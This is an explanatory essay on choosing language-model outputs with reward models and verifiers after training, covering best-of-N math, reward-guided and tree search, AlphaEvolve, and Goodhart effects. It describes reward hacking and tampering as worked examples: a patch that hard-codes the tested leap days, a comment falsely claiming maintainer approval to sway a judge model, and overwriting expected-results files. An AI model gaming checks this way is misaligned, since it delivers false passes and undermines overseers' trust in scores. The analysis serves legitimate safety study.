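# Choosing outputs with reward models and verifiers after training: does selection create an incentive to influence the scorer?

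## Scoring a model's outputs after training ends

Inference-time selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without further training. The system samples several answers to the same request, a second program or model grades them, and the user receives the answer with the best grade. Engineers use the method for code, mathematics and ordinary conversation, most often in the form of best-of-N sampling. It requires more computation per request, and the grader's accuracy limits the quality of the results. Graders make mistakes, which links the method to an older worry in AI safety research that an AI agent rewarded for its actions would have a motive to interfere with the source of the reward. It is less clear whether selecting among the outputs of a model that no longer learns creates such a motive, and which part of the system would have it.

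### Sampling, weights and scorers

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The surrounding software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different answers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines a language model as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses, so each answer is one draw from the distribution for its prompt.

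The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training. Each training step runs the model on an example or a task, measures the result and changes the weights slightly to make better outputs more probable. This change is called a weight update. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a single number called the reward. Updates normally stop once developers deploy the model, which is then described as frozen. A frozen model can still follow instructions and take account of corrections in its prompt, but nothing carries over from one request to the next unless some part of the system writes it into a later prompt.

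A scorer is anything that grades outputs at this stage. One common kind is the reward model, which developers train to predict how highly people would rate an output. The training data are usually pairs of answers labeled with the one a person preferred, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Sriraman and Block conclude that if people only compare answers, there may be no true numerical reward for the model to approximate, only an ordering.

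A verifier is a program or model that checks whether an output is correct, for example by running tests on code or comparing an arithmetic answer with a known result. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, point out that verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Insecure code can pass its tests, and flawed reasoning can arrive at the right number. To catch flawed reasoning, step-level verifiers score each line of a derivation, so a search procedure can drop a bad line before the model builds on it. Reward-guided decoding goes further by letting a scorer influence which tokens the model chooses as it writes.

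### Eight patches and a test suite

Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February and a developer asks a model for a fix. The system uses best-of-N sampling with N equal to eight, so it sends the same prompt to the frozen model eight times and gets back eight candidate patches. It applies each patch to a fresh copy of the program and scores the patch by how many of the project's twenty tests pass. Three patches do not compile and score zero. Three stop the crash but break something else, and pass between fourteen and eighteen tests. Two pass all twenty. The selector, the rule that picks a candidate by score, takes the highest score and breaks the tie at random. The developer sees only the selected patch.

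One of the two winning patches corrects the leap-year rule. The other checks for the three leap days used in the tests and returns the expected answers for them. Both patches get the same results on every test, so the developer has an even chance of receiving the worse one.

The procedure did not change the model's weights, so if the developer repeats the request, the model will produce patches with the same probabilities as before, including the bad one. The selector used the scores to rank the candidates, and the model never received them. Only the ranking affects the choice, so multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the choice unchanged, as Sriraman and Block observe. However, the output that people receive follows a different distribution from the model's own. The difference grows with N and has a simple mathematical form.

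Several variants share this structure. In rejection sampling, which Dorner and colleagues compare with best-of-N, the system keeps drawing until one candidate's score clears a fixed threshold, so the number of draws varies. Majority voting takes the most common final answer and needs no separate scorer. Developers' documents tend to call all of these methods "parallel test-time compute", meaning extra computation used for many parallel attempts rather than one longer chain of reasoning. The frozen model, the scorer and the selector form a combined system, and some statements that are false of the model alone are true of that system. For example, only the combined system reliably returns high-scoring patches.

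### Reward that arrives after training

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines when an agent that maximizes its future reward has an instrumental goal to cause an event: the agent can cause the event, and the event raises its observed reward. In practice the reward comes from a computer program, the sensors that feed it, and the people who can revise it. Rewriting the program so that it always returns its maximum can meet both conditions, and so can stopping people from correcting it. Given some further premises about how the agent plans and what it values, the conclusion is that a sufficiently capable agent would protect or seize whatever supplies its reward. The usual reply is that a policy (the rule by which an agent turns situations into actions) receives no more reward once it is trained and deployed. The training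 procedure used the reward to update weights, so after training there is no supply left to protect. Everitt and colleagues' analysis leaves room for this reply, since they model agents that learn during deployment. They expect many of their results to carry over "in some form" to training in separate phases, but they don't work out the details.

Inference-time scoring complicates the reply that there is "no more reward" after training. After deployment, a scorer still computes a number much like a reward, sometimes with the same kind of reward model that developers use in training, and that number determines which patch enters the code base. A patch with an inflated score can displace a better one. But the score doesn't change the model's weights, and in plain best-of-N no later output depends on it. "No more reward" therefore combines several claims, and one can be true while another is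 false, as the table shows.

| Use of the score | Changes the weights | Decides which output people use | Enters a later prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Not directly | Usually not |
| Plain best-of-N sampling | No | Yes | No |
| Search that reports scores back to the model | No | Yes | Yes |

Some search methods give the model in-context feedback by putting scores or comments on its earlier outputs into its prompt. Later outputs can then depend on this feedback, even though the model's weights don't change. A model in this loop is closer to the agent in the original argument than a model whose answers another program ranks and discards.

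"Incentive" is ambiguous here too. In the calendar example, an incentive to special-case the tests exists because doing so raises the score. Sampling reveals it only if at least one of the eight patches special-cases the tests, since a selector can only choose among patches the model has produced. The incentive counts as pursued when the behaviour occurs, even if we don't know why the model wrote the bad patch. It may have done so by chance or out of a habit from training.

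### Exploiting, misleading and altering

Exploiting a scorer means gaining from an error it already contains. The patch with the three leap days exploits a gap in the test suite, which still runs as its programmers wrote it.

Misleading a scorer means corrupting its judgement through what it reads. Suppose the developer replaces the test suite with a judge model, a language model instructed to grade patches. One patch includes a comment claiming that the maintainers have already approved the fix, and the judge grades it higher than it would grade the same code without the comment.

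Altering a scorer means changing its code, its data or the environment it runs in. For example, a patch alters the scorer if it overwrites the file of expected results during testing so that every comparison succeeds.

Everitt and colleagues make a related distinction for reinforcement learning. They separate gaming a reward function from tampering, which is improper influence on the reward process itself, whether on the reward function or on the information that reaches it. Exploiting the scorer corresponds to gaming, and altering its code corresponds to tampering with the reward function. Misleading the scorer resembles both. A false comment distorts the information the judge receives, but it is part of what the judge is supposed to read, and it works only because the judge already makes the error of accepting such claims. The difference between exploiting and misleading is therefore partly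 one of degree. Altering is easier to distinguish because it requires a candidate that can act. A patch that runs on the machine holding the tests might be able to change them, whereas a poem given to a reward model cannot overwrite the model's files.

### Selection in working systems

Public accounts of selection with a learned scorer mostly concern benchmark results. An early one is Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), which covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers sampled many independent lines of reasoning for each question and picked one without knowing the right answer, either by majority vote or with a scoring model. On GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, Claude reached 84.8% with a learned scorer and computation equivalent to 256 samples, and accuracy kept rising beyond what majority voting could reach. Anthropic said the deployed model did not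 offer parallel sampling. It also used an internal scoring model for some of its Claude 4 results. *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, called the presentation of those results arguably misleading because users could not access the version that produced them.

In September 2025, Anthropic described a procedure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was close to the calendar example. It was applied to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems that uses hidden tests to decide whether a fix counts. The system made several parallel attempts, discarded the patches that broke the repository's visible regression tests (checks that existing functions still work), and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised the score to 82.0%, from an average of 77.2% over ten trials without the extra computation. The hidden tests played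 no part in the choice, so they measured the gain independently of the scoring model. Anthropic did not disclose how many attempts the system made or how the scoring model was trained.

Other groups have published more detail about how their selection works. OpenHands, which develops a software agent for coding, trained a critic to predict reward and used it to pick among five attempts at each problem. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports that the score rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. The developers took the success signal from unit tests and propagated it backward through each recorded attempt, so the critic could also miss whatever the tests missed. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab built a system that produces ten pairs of a candidate edit and a test for each problem. The three edits that pass the most tests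 go on to a separate selection stage. The frozen model therefore writes both the candidates and part of the scorer.

OpenAI sells parallel computation as a product but has said little about how the final answer is selected. It described gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking in a ChatGPT setting that uses parallel test-time compute. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) similarly describes GPT-5.5 Pro as "the same underlying model" in a parallel setting. Neither description specifies a scorer or a rule for arriving at the final answer, which could come from a vote, a reward model, or a further pass in which the model merges its attempts. A plain vote would leave no separate scorer to influence. OpenAI treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for the Pro setting, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks.

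Program search is the best-documented use outside benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that starts from an existing program and tries to improve it. Gemini language models propose new programs, automated evaluators run and score them, and a database determines which programs go into future prompts. The loop does not retrain Gemini. By the time of publication, one scheduling rule found this way had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year, recovering on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

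Google has since opened the system to paying customers, announcing general availability on 9 July 2026 in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). The customer supplies the starting program and the evaluator. The payments company Klarna reports that its search went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. The software firm JetBrains stresses that its engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the release decision. These testimonials are good evidence that firms use the system, but weaker evidence of how much they gain, because they appear on the vendor's own page.

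In a tutorial, Google explains that AlphaEvolve rewrites only the code between two markers, while the evaluation code stays outside them, so Gemini "cannot change how a candidate is scored". This prevents direct edits to the scorer, but it does not by itself stop a candidate from altering the scorer when it runs. The customer has to guard against that, since according to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, whoever hosts the evaluator is responsible for its networking, security and access controls. Even a scorer that cannot be altered can be exploited, and Google Cloud advises against using a language model's raw grades as the live score, calling them "quick to reward-hack".

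The tutorial also uses in-context feedback. When a candidate program breaks a rule, the evaluator returns a score of minus infinity and explains the fault, and Gemini receives that explanation for the next round. A program that breaks no rule gets a number. In Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, the evaluator combines its measurements into one overall score for AlphaEvolve to maximize.

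Google gives conflicting advice on how strictly that score should punish errors. Google Cloud recommends making correctness a hard gate, so that a wrong program fails however fast it runs, and calls this the primary defence against gaming the metric. But Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving partial credit, for instance 0.8 to a program that passes four tests out of five, and expressing even hard constraints as soft penalties, because a graded score gives the search more information than a pass or a fail. The same page recommends very large penalties against reward hacking. A designer who gives partial credit has to set those penalties high enough that no gain in speed can outweigh a failed test.

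## How selection changes what a model produces

Selection methods differ in how much of an answer the model writes before a scorer first grades it. In best-of-N sampling, the scorer grades only complete answers. In beam search, it grades a solution step by step, and in reward-guided decoding it can grade every token. In evolutionary search, it grades whole programs, and the next candidates are built from the highest-scoring ones. The timing matters because each round of selection makes high-scoring outputs more probable, and these increases multiply when one round builds on another.

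### The best-of-N distribution

The probability of each output under best-of-N has an exact formula, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive on the assumption that no two outputs have the same score. Take any output y. Let p(y) be the probability that the model produces y in a single draw, F(y) the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and G(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all N independently drawn candidates do, which has probability F(y)^N. By the same reasoning, it scores strictly lower with probability G(y)^N. Subtracting leaves the probability that the winner is y itself:

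P(y wins) = F(y)^N − G(y)^N

This formula limits how much selection can favour any one output. The right-hand side factors into two brackets:

F^N − G^N = (F − G) × (F^(N−1) + F^(N−2)G + … + G^(N−1))

The first bracket equals p(y), and the second has N terms, none larger than 1, so best-of-N makes an output at most N times as probable. The same limit holds for any selector that returns one of its N candidates, because the model must draw an output before it can be selected, and the chance of drawing y at least once in N attempts is at most N × p(y). Best-of-N therefore cannot produce an output whose probability under the model is zero.

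Few outputs are strictly impossible, though, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, unless the sampling software cuts off the unlikely ones. In practice, the limit is more useful as a bound on rare outputs. If the model writes something once in a trillion attempts, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in a billion requests.

The same limit applies to good answers. Sriraman and Block point out that N must be very large when the model puts much less probability on high-reward outputs than the policy it has to match. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this with what they call coverage, the average ratio of an ideal policy's probabilities to the model's. If the ideal policy always returned a proof that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts, the ratio would be 1,000.

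Suppose the model writes an exploit in one answer out of 1,000, and the scorer ranks the exploit above every honest answer. Selection then returns the exploit whenever the N candidates include it at least once, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. This is about 1% with ten candidates, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

How often selection picks an exploit depends heavily on where its score ranks among the model's answers. If 1% of the answers score higher, increasing the number of samples, N, first raises the exploit's chance of being selected and then lowers it toward zero, because a large sample almost always includes a higher-scoring answer.

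| Candidates (N) | Exploit wins if nothing outscores it | Exploit wins if 1% of answers outscore it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.003% |

Heavy selection therefore makes errors more common only if they score at the very top. An exploit with a good but not top score becomes rarer than it would be without selection.

### Measuring the whole shift

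KL divergence summarizes the change across all outputs. It is the average, over the outputs that selection returns, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. It is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a typical increase in probability by a factor of about 2.7. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between best-of-N and the model's own distribution is at most log N − (N−1)/N. This bound is about 1.835 nats for N = 16 and about 5.91 nats for N = 1,000.

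To derive the bound, we can line up the model's outputs from lowest to highest score along a segment from 0 to 1, giving each output a stretch as long as its probability. Drawing one output is then equivalent to picking a uniformly random point on the segment, and taking the best of N draws is equivalent to taking the highest of N such points. At position u, the highest point has density N × u^(N−1), whose logarithm is log N + (N−1) log u. The average of log u for the highest point is −1/N, so the logarithm of the density averages to log N − (N−1)/N. This is an upper bound on the divergence because the returned output doesn't show where in its stretch the point fell, and losing that information can't increase the divergence.

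Earlier papers had treated the expression as an exact value. Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model has two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the expression keeps growing with N. The expression is accurate when every output is so improbable that N draws rarely repeat one. In some tests with a Gemma model on prompts with few plausible answers, such as a question about the capital of France, it was already clearly too high at around twenty candidates.

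A low divergence suggests that selection has preserved most of the model's abilities, and the same paper proposes that compliance teams could use the bound to show that a deployed system stays close to a safe reference model. But a low divergence is weak evidence that rare behaviour is unchanged, because KL divergence is an average over all outputs. In the example above, selecting from ten candidates makes the exploit about ten times as common, yet if outputs are classed only as exploit or honest, the divergence is only about 0.014 nats.

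By the scorer's ranking, a best-of-N answer beats a fresh single draw from the model at most N/(N+1) of the time, or about 94% for N = 16. This is because the fresh draw is one of N+1 independent draws from the same model, each equally likely to rank first.

### Soft selection and thresholds

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so a candidate that scores 0.91 always beats one that scores 0.90, just as it beats one that scores 0.10. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the final choice with a random draw in which each candidate's probability is proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ is a temperature. When λ is near zero, the draw almost always picks the top-scoring candidate, as best-of-N does. Every candidate has nearly the same chance when λ is very high, so the returned answer closely follows the model's own distribution.

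In the calendar example, suppose the score is the share of tests passed, and the three middling patches pass fourteen, sixteen and eighteen of the twenty tests. At λ = 0.1, each of the two patches with a perfect score is chosen 39% of the time. One of the three middling patches is chosen 22% of the time, and the patches that don't compile are almost never chosen. Compared with best-of-N, the developer is less likely to receive the patch that special-cases the tests, but also less likely to receive the correct one, because the two have the same score and softening the choice can't separate them.

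As the number of candidates N grows with the temperature λ fixed, the output distribution approaches a tilted distribution, which multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* proves that the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/N, with a constant that depends strongly on λ. For scores between 0 and 1, sixteen candidates guarantee a divergence below 0.02 nats at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 55,000 candidates to guarantee a divergence of 0.1 nats.

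*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far soft selection can shift a model's output distribution. With scores rescaled to spread evenly between 0 and 1, selecting from sixteen candidates at λ = 1 shifts the distribution by at most 0.90 nats. Lowering the temperature to zero raises this bound to log 16, or 2.77 nats, which is looser than the 1.835-nat bound for ordinary best-of-N.

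Another variant, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and returns the highest-scoring candidate. The result is within 0.007 nats of a tilted distribution with the same average score, and the designer has only one setting to tune. Khalaf and colleagues recommend these gentler rules because selecting too hard on an imperfect score can lower true quality.

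Rejection sampling against a fixed threshold draws answers until one clears the threshold, so no preset N limits the number of draws. If a share w of the model's answers clears the threshold, each of those answers becomes 1/w times as probable, and the system needs 1/w draws on average. If the threshold is so high that only the one-in-1,000 exploit clears it, the system returns the exploit every time, after about 1,000 draws on average. Best-of-1,000 uses a similar number of draws and returns the exploit 63% of the time. Beirami and colleagues conclude that thresholds raise the score more for a given amount of computation, while best-of-N achieves a better win rate for a given divergence.

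### Reward-guided decoding

At each position in reward-guided decoding, the frozen model gives probabilities for the next token, a scorer grades the text with each likely token added, and the software combines the two. The rule in Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, is a weighted sum:

token score = model's output for the token + w × reward of the text so far with the token added

The method considers only the k most probable tokens. The greedy version picks the one with the highest combined score, and the stochastic version samples one with probability proportional to its exponentiated score. The software then adds the token to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Setting w to zero restores ordinary decoding.

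With a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, ten candidate tokens per step and a reward weight of 1.5, ARGS raised average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. The same reward model guided the decoding and measured the result, so the gain mainly confirms that ARGS optimizes the reward it is given. A separate comparison judged by GPT-4 is more informative, and ARGS won or tied 64.33% of the time. Raising the reward weight past a certain point lowered the average reward. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours tokens that score well immediately but make the complete answer worse.

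The N-fold limit does not apply to greedy ARGS, which can choose a token that the model would pick once in 10,000 draws if the token is among the top k and its reward is high enough. It still cannot choose a token outside the top k.

Grading an unfinished answer is hard because its quality depends on how it will end. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a separate prefix scorer to predict the average reward the frozen model would earn by completing the answer from that point. One way to train the scorer is to let the model finish many answers and use each final reward as the target for every earlier position. Another is to make each prediction match the average prediction one token later.

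Controlled decoding uses the prefix scorer in two ways. In the token-by-token version, the software multiplies each token's probability by exp(λ × predicted reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger λ means stronger optimization, unlike a larger temperature. If predicted rewards lie between 0 and 1, no token can become more than e^λ times as probable (about 7.4 times for λ = 2).

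The blockwise version applies best-of-N to short stretches of text. The model writes several continuations of a fixed length, the system keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and the model continues from there. Mudgal and colleagues needed up to ten times fewer candidates to reach the same reward as best-of-N over whole answers. Users also wait less, since the system can show them each block after choosing it.

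### Beam and tree search

For mathematics and code, the natural unit of selection is a reasoning step. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a typical beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called beams. For each beam, the model proposes four possible next steps, using a double line break to mark where a step ends. A step-level verifier scores all the proposals, and the system keeps the best ones as the new beams. The search runs for at most twenty steps.

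Tree search generalizes this procedure. Each partial solution is a node whose branches are the possible next steps, and methods differ in which node they expand next. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao and colleagues, 2023) introduced this way of describing language-model reasoning. Best-of-N is the simplest case. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) describes it as a beam search of depth one and width N.

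Grading more often does not always improve results. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), beam search did better on harder questions and with small budgets, while best-of-N did better on easier questions and with large budgets. Choosing the method by difficulty and budget about matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for instance 16 generations instead of 64.

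### How the increases multiply

Suppose an exploit in a coding task takes two steps. The model might first add a function that detects when tests are running, then add code that returns the expected answers during tests. If it takes the first step with probability 1/100, and the second with probability 1/100 once it has taken the first, it writes the whole exploit in one of every 10,000 answers on average.

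If a model produces each step of a two-step exploit with probability 1%, a single answer contains the full exploit 0.01% of the time. Best-of-10 over whole answers raises this to at most about 0.1%. Suppose the system instead draws ten versions of the first step, keeps the best, and then does the same for the second. At each step, at least one of the ten drafts contains the exploit's step with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If the scorer ranks such drafts above the others at both steps, the system returns the full exploit about 0.9% of the time. Both procedures generate roughly ten answers' worth of text, but best-of-N over whole answers would need about 92 candidates to return the exploit as often.

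The calculation assumes that the scorer rates each step of the exploit above the alternatives. If it rates the first step the same as the alternatives and only the second step higher, the exploit is selected about 0.1% of the time, as it is under best-of-10. If it rates the first step below every alternative, the exploit is selected only when all ten drafts contain that step, which happens once in 10^20 attempts. Step-by-step grading can therefore suppress an exploit much more effectively than grading at the end, provided that the scorer gives the early steps low scores.

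A prefix scorer that predicts the final score can score an exploit's first step higher solely because of what may follow. If the model completes the exploit one time in a hundred after that step, the expected final score rises slightly. Hard selection picks the highest-scoring draft however small its lead, so this slight rise is enough when the drafts are otherwise equal. Ordinary differences between drafts, or noise in the predictions, will often outweigh it.

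The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Best-of-N at one step raises that step's probability at most N-fold, so over T steps the whole output can become at most N^T times as probable. With ten candidates at each of twenty steps, the limit is 10^20. An output with probability zero stays at zero, but a limit this large barely restricts how probable a rare output can become. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) makes a parallel observation about an ideal guided policy, under which a complete output of H steps can become 2^H times as probable even if no single step becomes more than twice as probable.

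A similar limit applies to beam search. If the system starts with B beams and draws M continuations from each beam at each of T steps, selection can make an output at most B × M^T times as probable. With four continuations per beam and twenty steps, the limit is about a trillion times B.

Divergence grows more slowly, adding up across blocks. Beirami and colleagues show that blockwise selection with N candidates per block moves the distribution by at most (log N − (N−1)/N) times the average number of blocks. Ten candidates per block over twenty blocks give a bound of about 28 nats, compared with 1.4 for ten whole answers. Best-of-N over whole answers would need about four trillion candidates for its bound to reach 28 nats. These are upper bounds, and actual shifts can be much smaller. Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons below 10 nats because models beyond that point showed clear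 signs of overfitting to the reward.

The same multiplication makes step-by-step selection efficient for honest work. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* analyses a simplified case in which the score of a sequence is the average score of its independent parts. If an answer has twenty steps, each good with probability one half, drawing two versions of every step and keeping the better one gives fifteen good steps on average. Drawing two whole answers and keeping the better one gives about eleven, because a good step in one answer can't replace a bad step in the other. A single answer contains fifteen or more good steps only about once in 48 draws.

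Small errors in the verifier also multiply across steps. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example with three letters, in which every string without the letter "c" is equally good. Their verifier is accurate except that it slightly overrates partial strings ending in "a". If it overrates them by 10%, each step picks "a" about 52% of the time rather than 50%. The error is hard to notice at any one step, but after a hundred steps a string made entirely of "a"s is about 105 times as probable as it should be.

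One remedy for a verifier that misjudges partial answers is backtracking. The algorithm moves at random through the tree of partial answers, either adding a step or erasing the last one, so it can use later scores to correct earlier mistakes. If the scores for complete answers are exact, the answers eventually follow the intended tilted distribution despite the errors on partial ones. Backtracking doesn't remove the advantage of a complete answer that gets a high score through an exploit, because the algorithm treats the final score as correct.

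### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search, the method behind AlphaEvolve, repeats selection across generations. The outputs selected in one generation become the parents that the model edits to produce the next. Practical systems usually keep several different parents so that one early success does not dominate the search.

The N-fold limit holds within each generation for a given prompt, but the prompt changes as winning programs are added to it. A program that the model would almost never write from the original request may be an ordinary edit to a parent that already contains most of it. Suppose an exploit needs three edits, each of which the model makes with probability 1/100 once the previous one is in place. The model would write the whole exploit in a single attempt with probability one in a million. If the system draws 100 programs per generation and the evaluator ranks each partial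 exploit first, each edit takes about 1.6 generations on average, so the complete exploit appears after roughly five generations and 500 programs. Best-of-500 from the original prompt would find it about 0.05% of the time.

This is faster than plain best-of-N only if the evaluator gives credit for the intermediate programs and the model builds on the parents in its prompt. The prompt doesn't need to include scores, because the choice of parents already carries the evaluator's ranking into the next generation. Beam search also builds on earlier winners, but it stops when the answer is complete. An evolutionary search can continue for as long as its operator pays for it, so the number of steps T in the limit N^T has no built-in maximum.

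### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Selection and reinforcement learning can both aim to maximize the expected score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The exact solution is the tilted distribution. Aminian and colleagues treat best-of-N and reinforcement learning from human feedback as two ways of approximating it, and Khalaf and colleagues present their Poisson variant of best-of-N as a way to approximate the trained model without doing the training.

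Mudgal and colleagues distinguish methods that improve the generator by changing its weights from add-ons that steer a frozen model. A model trained on the reward can produce the improved answer in a single attempt, but changing the reward normally requires more training. A selection system needs extra computation on every request, but its operator can replace the scorer at any time.

Reinforcement learning also starts from what the model can already produce. Sriraman and Block note that current training methods rely on parallel sampling to estimate rewards, and an update can't directly reinforce an output that never appears in a sample. But each update changes the model that produces the next samples, so an output too rare to appear in the first round can become common enough to appear in a later one.

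Developers can train a model to imitate its own best-of-N outputs, as Beirami and colleagues report that Llama 2's developers did. Suppose the imitation is perfect, N is ten, and one in 1,000 of the original model's answers contains an exploit that outscores all other answers. After one round of training, 1% of the new model's individual answers contain the exploit. Each later round selects from the latest model's answers, so the share rises to 9.5% after the second round, 63% after the third, and nearly 100% after the fourth. Four rounds of best-of-10 have the same effect as best-of-10,000 on the original model.

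Real training is less tidy because imitation is imperfect, updates are small, and a penalty for moving away from the original model can stop the drift. In the tilted distribution, with scores between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than exp(1/λ) times as probable as it was originally, however long training continues. Changes to the weights can also affect answers to prompts that weren't used in training. With plain best-of-N, the model's probability of writing the exploit stays at 0.1% after any number of requests, and removing the scorer restores the original distribution on the next request. But a model that has gone through the four rounds of training writes the exploit even without the scorer.

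## How selection favours a scorer's mistakes

Every learned scorer overrates some answers and underrates others, and a selector that takes the highest score is more likely to pick an overrated answer than an underrated one. Exploits are an extreme case of this problem. The damage depends on how large the errors can get and which answers they affect. With some kinds of error, best-of-N keeps improving the output as it draws more candidates, but with others, extra candidates eventually make the output worse than a single unselected answer.

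### The winner's curse

Suppose each candidate's score equals its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer is unbiased, since it overrates answers as often as it underrates them. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an average score of about 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so on average half of that score is true quality (about 1.77) and the other half is the scorer's error.

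Khalaf and colleagues compare this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's value. The selected answer is still much better than a single draw, whose quality averages 0. Adding more candidates keeps improving the selected answer, because higher scores still correlate with higher quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and error are independent, normal and centred on zero, the expected quality of an answer with a given score is

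score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error's standard deviation rises to 2, the winner of best-of-100 has an average score of 5.61 but an average true quality of only 1.12. Selection improves quality less when the scorer is noisier, but expected quality still rises with the score.

### Rare, large errors

Now suppose the scorer is perfect except for a glitch that adds 10 points to one answer in 1,000, regardless of quality. The table shows the average true quality of the selected answer under this scorer, a perfect scorer, and the scorer with Gaussian errors.

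| Candidates (N) | Perfect scorer | Gaussian error | Rare glitch of +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 3.10 | 2.50 |

With up to 100 candidates, the glitchy scorer does better than the one with Gaussian errors. With 1,000 candidates, the sample usually contains at least one answer with the bonus, and that answer wins even if it is mediocre. Quality recovers in very large samples because many candidates then have the bonus, and the selector picks the best of them.

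The recovery depends on every glitch being the same size. Suppose instead that sizes vary, and that glitches twice as large are a quarter as common. In a very large sample, the biggest glitch usually exceeds the next biggest by more than any plausible difference in quality. The selector then picks the answer with the biggest glitch, and the expected quality of that answer falls back to that of a random one.

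Statisticians call this kind of error heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Under the rule for glitches of varying size, 64% of draws above 4 are also above 5, compared with fewer than 1% under a normal distribution.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for answers whose score exceeds a threshold, as in rejection sampling. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, expected quality returns to the model's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough, expected quality rises without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

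It's hard to tell which case applies to real reward models, because nobody can observe the errors directly. Kwa and colleagues examined the distribution of rewards instead, since heavy-tailed errors would normally make the rewards heavy-tailed too. They graded 16,000 answers from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model called Starling, and the rewards looked approximately normal. A sample that size can't reveal errors much rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched for strings of tokens that Starling would rate highly. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama would write it with a probability of about 10^−582, which is too low for best-of-N ever to find it. This is reassuring about these two models, but both are small by current standards, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors.

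### Errors that depend on quality

Both theorems on thresholds assume that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to be false in practice. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that selecting for a high score can give a worse result on average than picking at random if error and quality are related, even when the scorer is unbiased, but never if they are independent.

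Suppose a scorer is accurate on good answers and erratic on bad ones. Half of a model's answers have quality 1, and the scorer always gives them a 1. The other half have quality −1, and the scorer gives them either +2 or −4 with equal probability. The bad answers' scores average −1, so the scorer is right on average about both kinds. But any bad answer that scores +2 beats every good answer. Ten candidates include at least one such answer 94% of the time, so best-of-10 returns a bad answer that often, compared with 50% for a single draw.

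Real scorers may behave like this when candidates are unlike the answers the scorers were trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on answers of moderate length, among which the longer ones are better. The model learns to reward length and continues to do so even in answers so long that extra length no longer helps. A review posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also objects to treating errors as random noise. An expert may judge an ordinary research proposal soundly, but the expert's rating could become worthless if the proposal contained skilled psychological manipulation.

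### Measuring overoptimization

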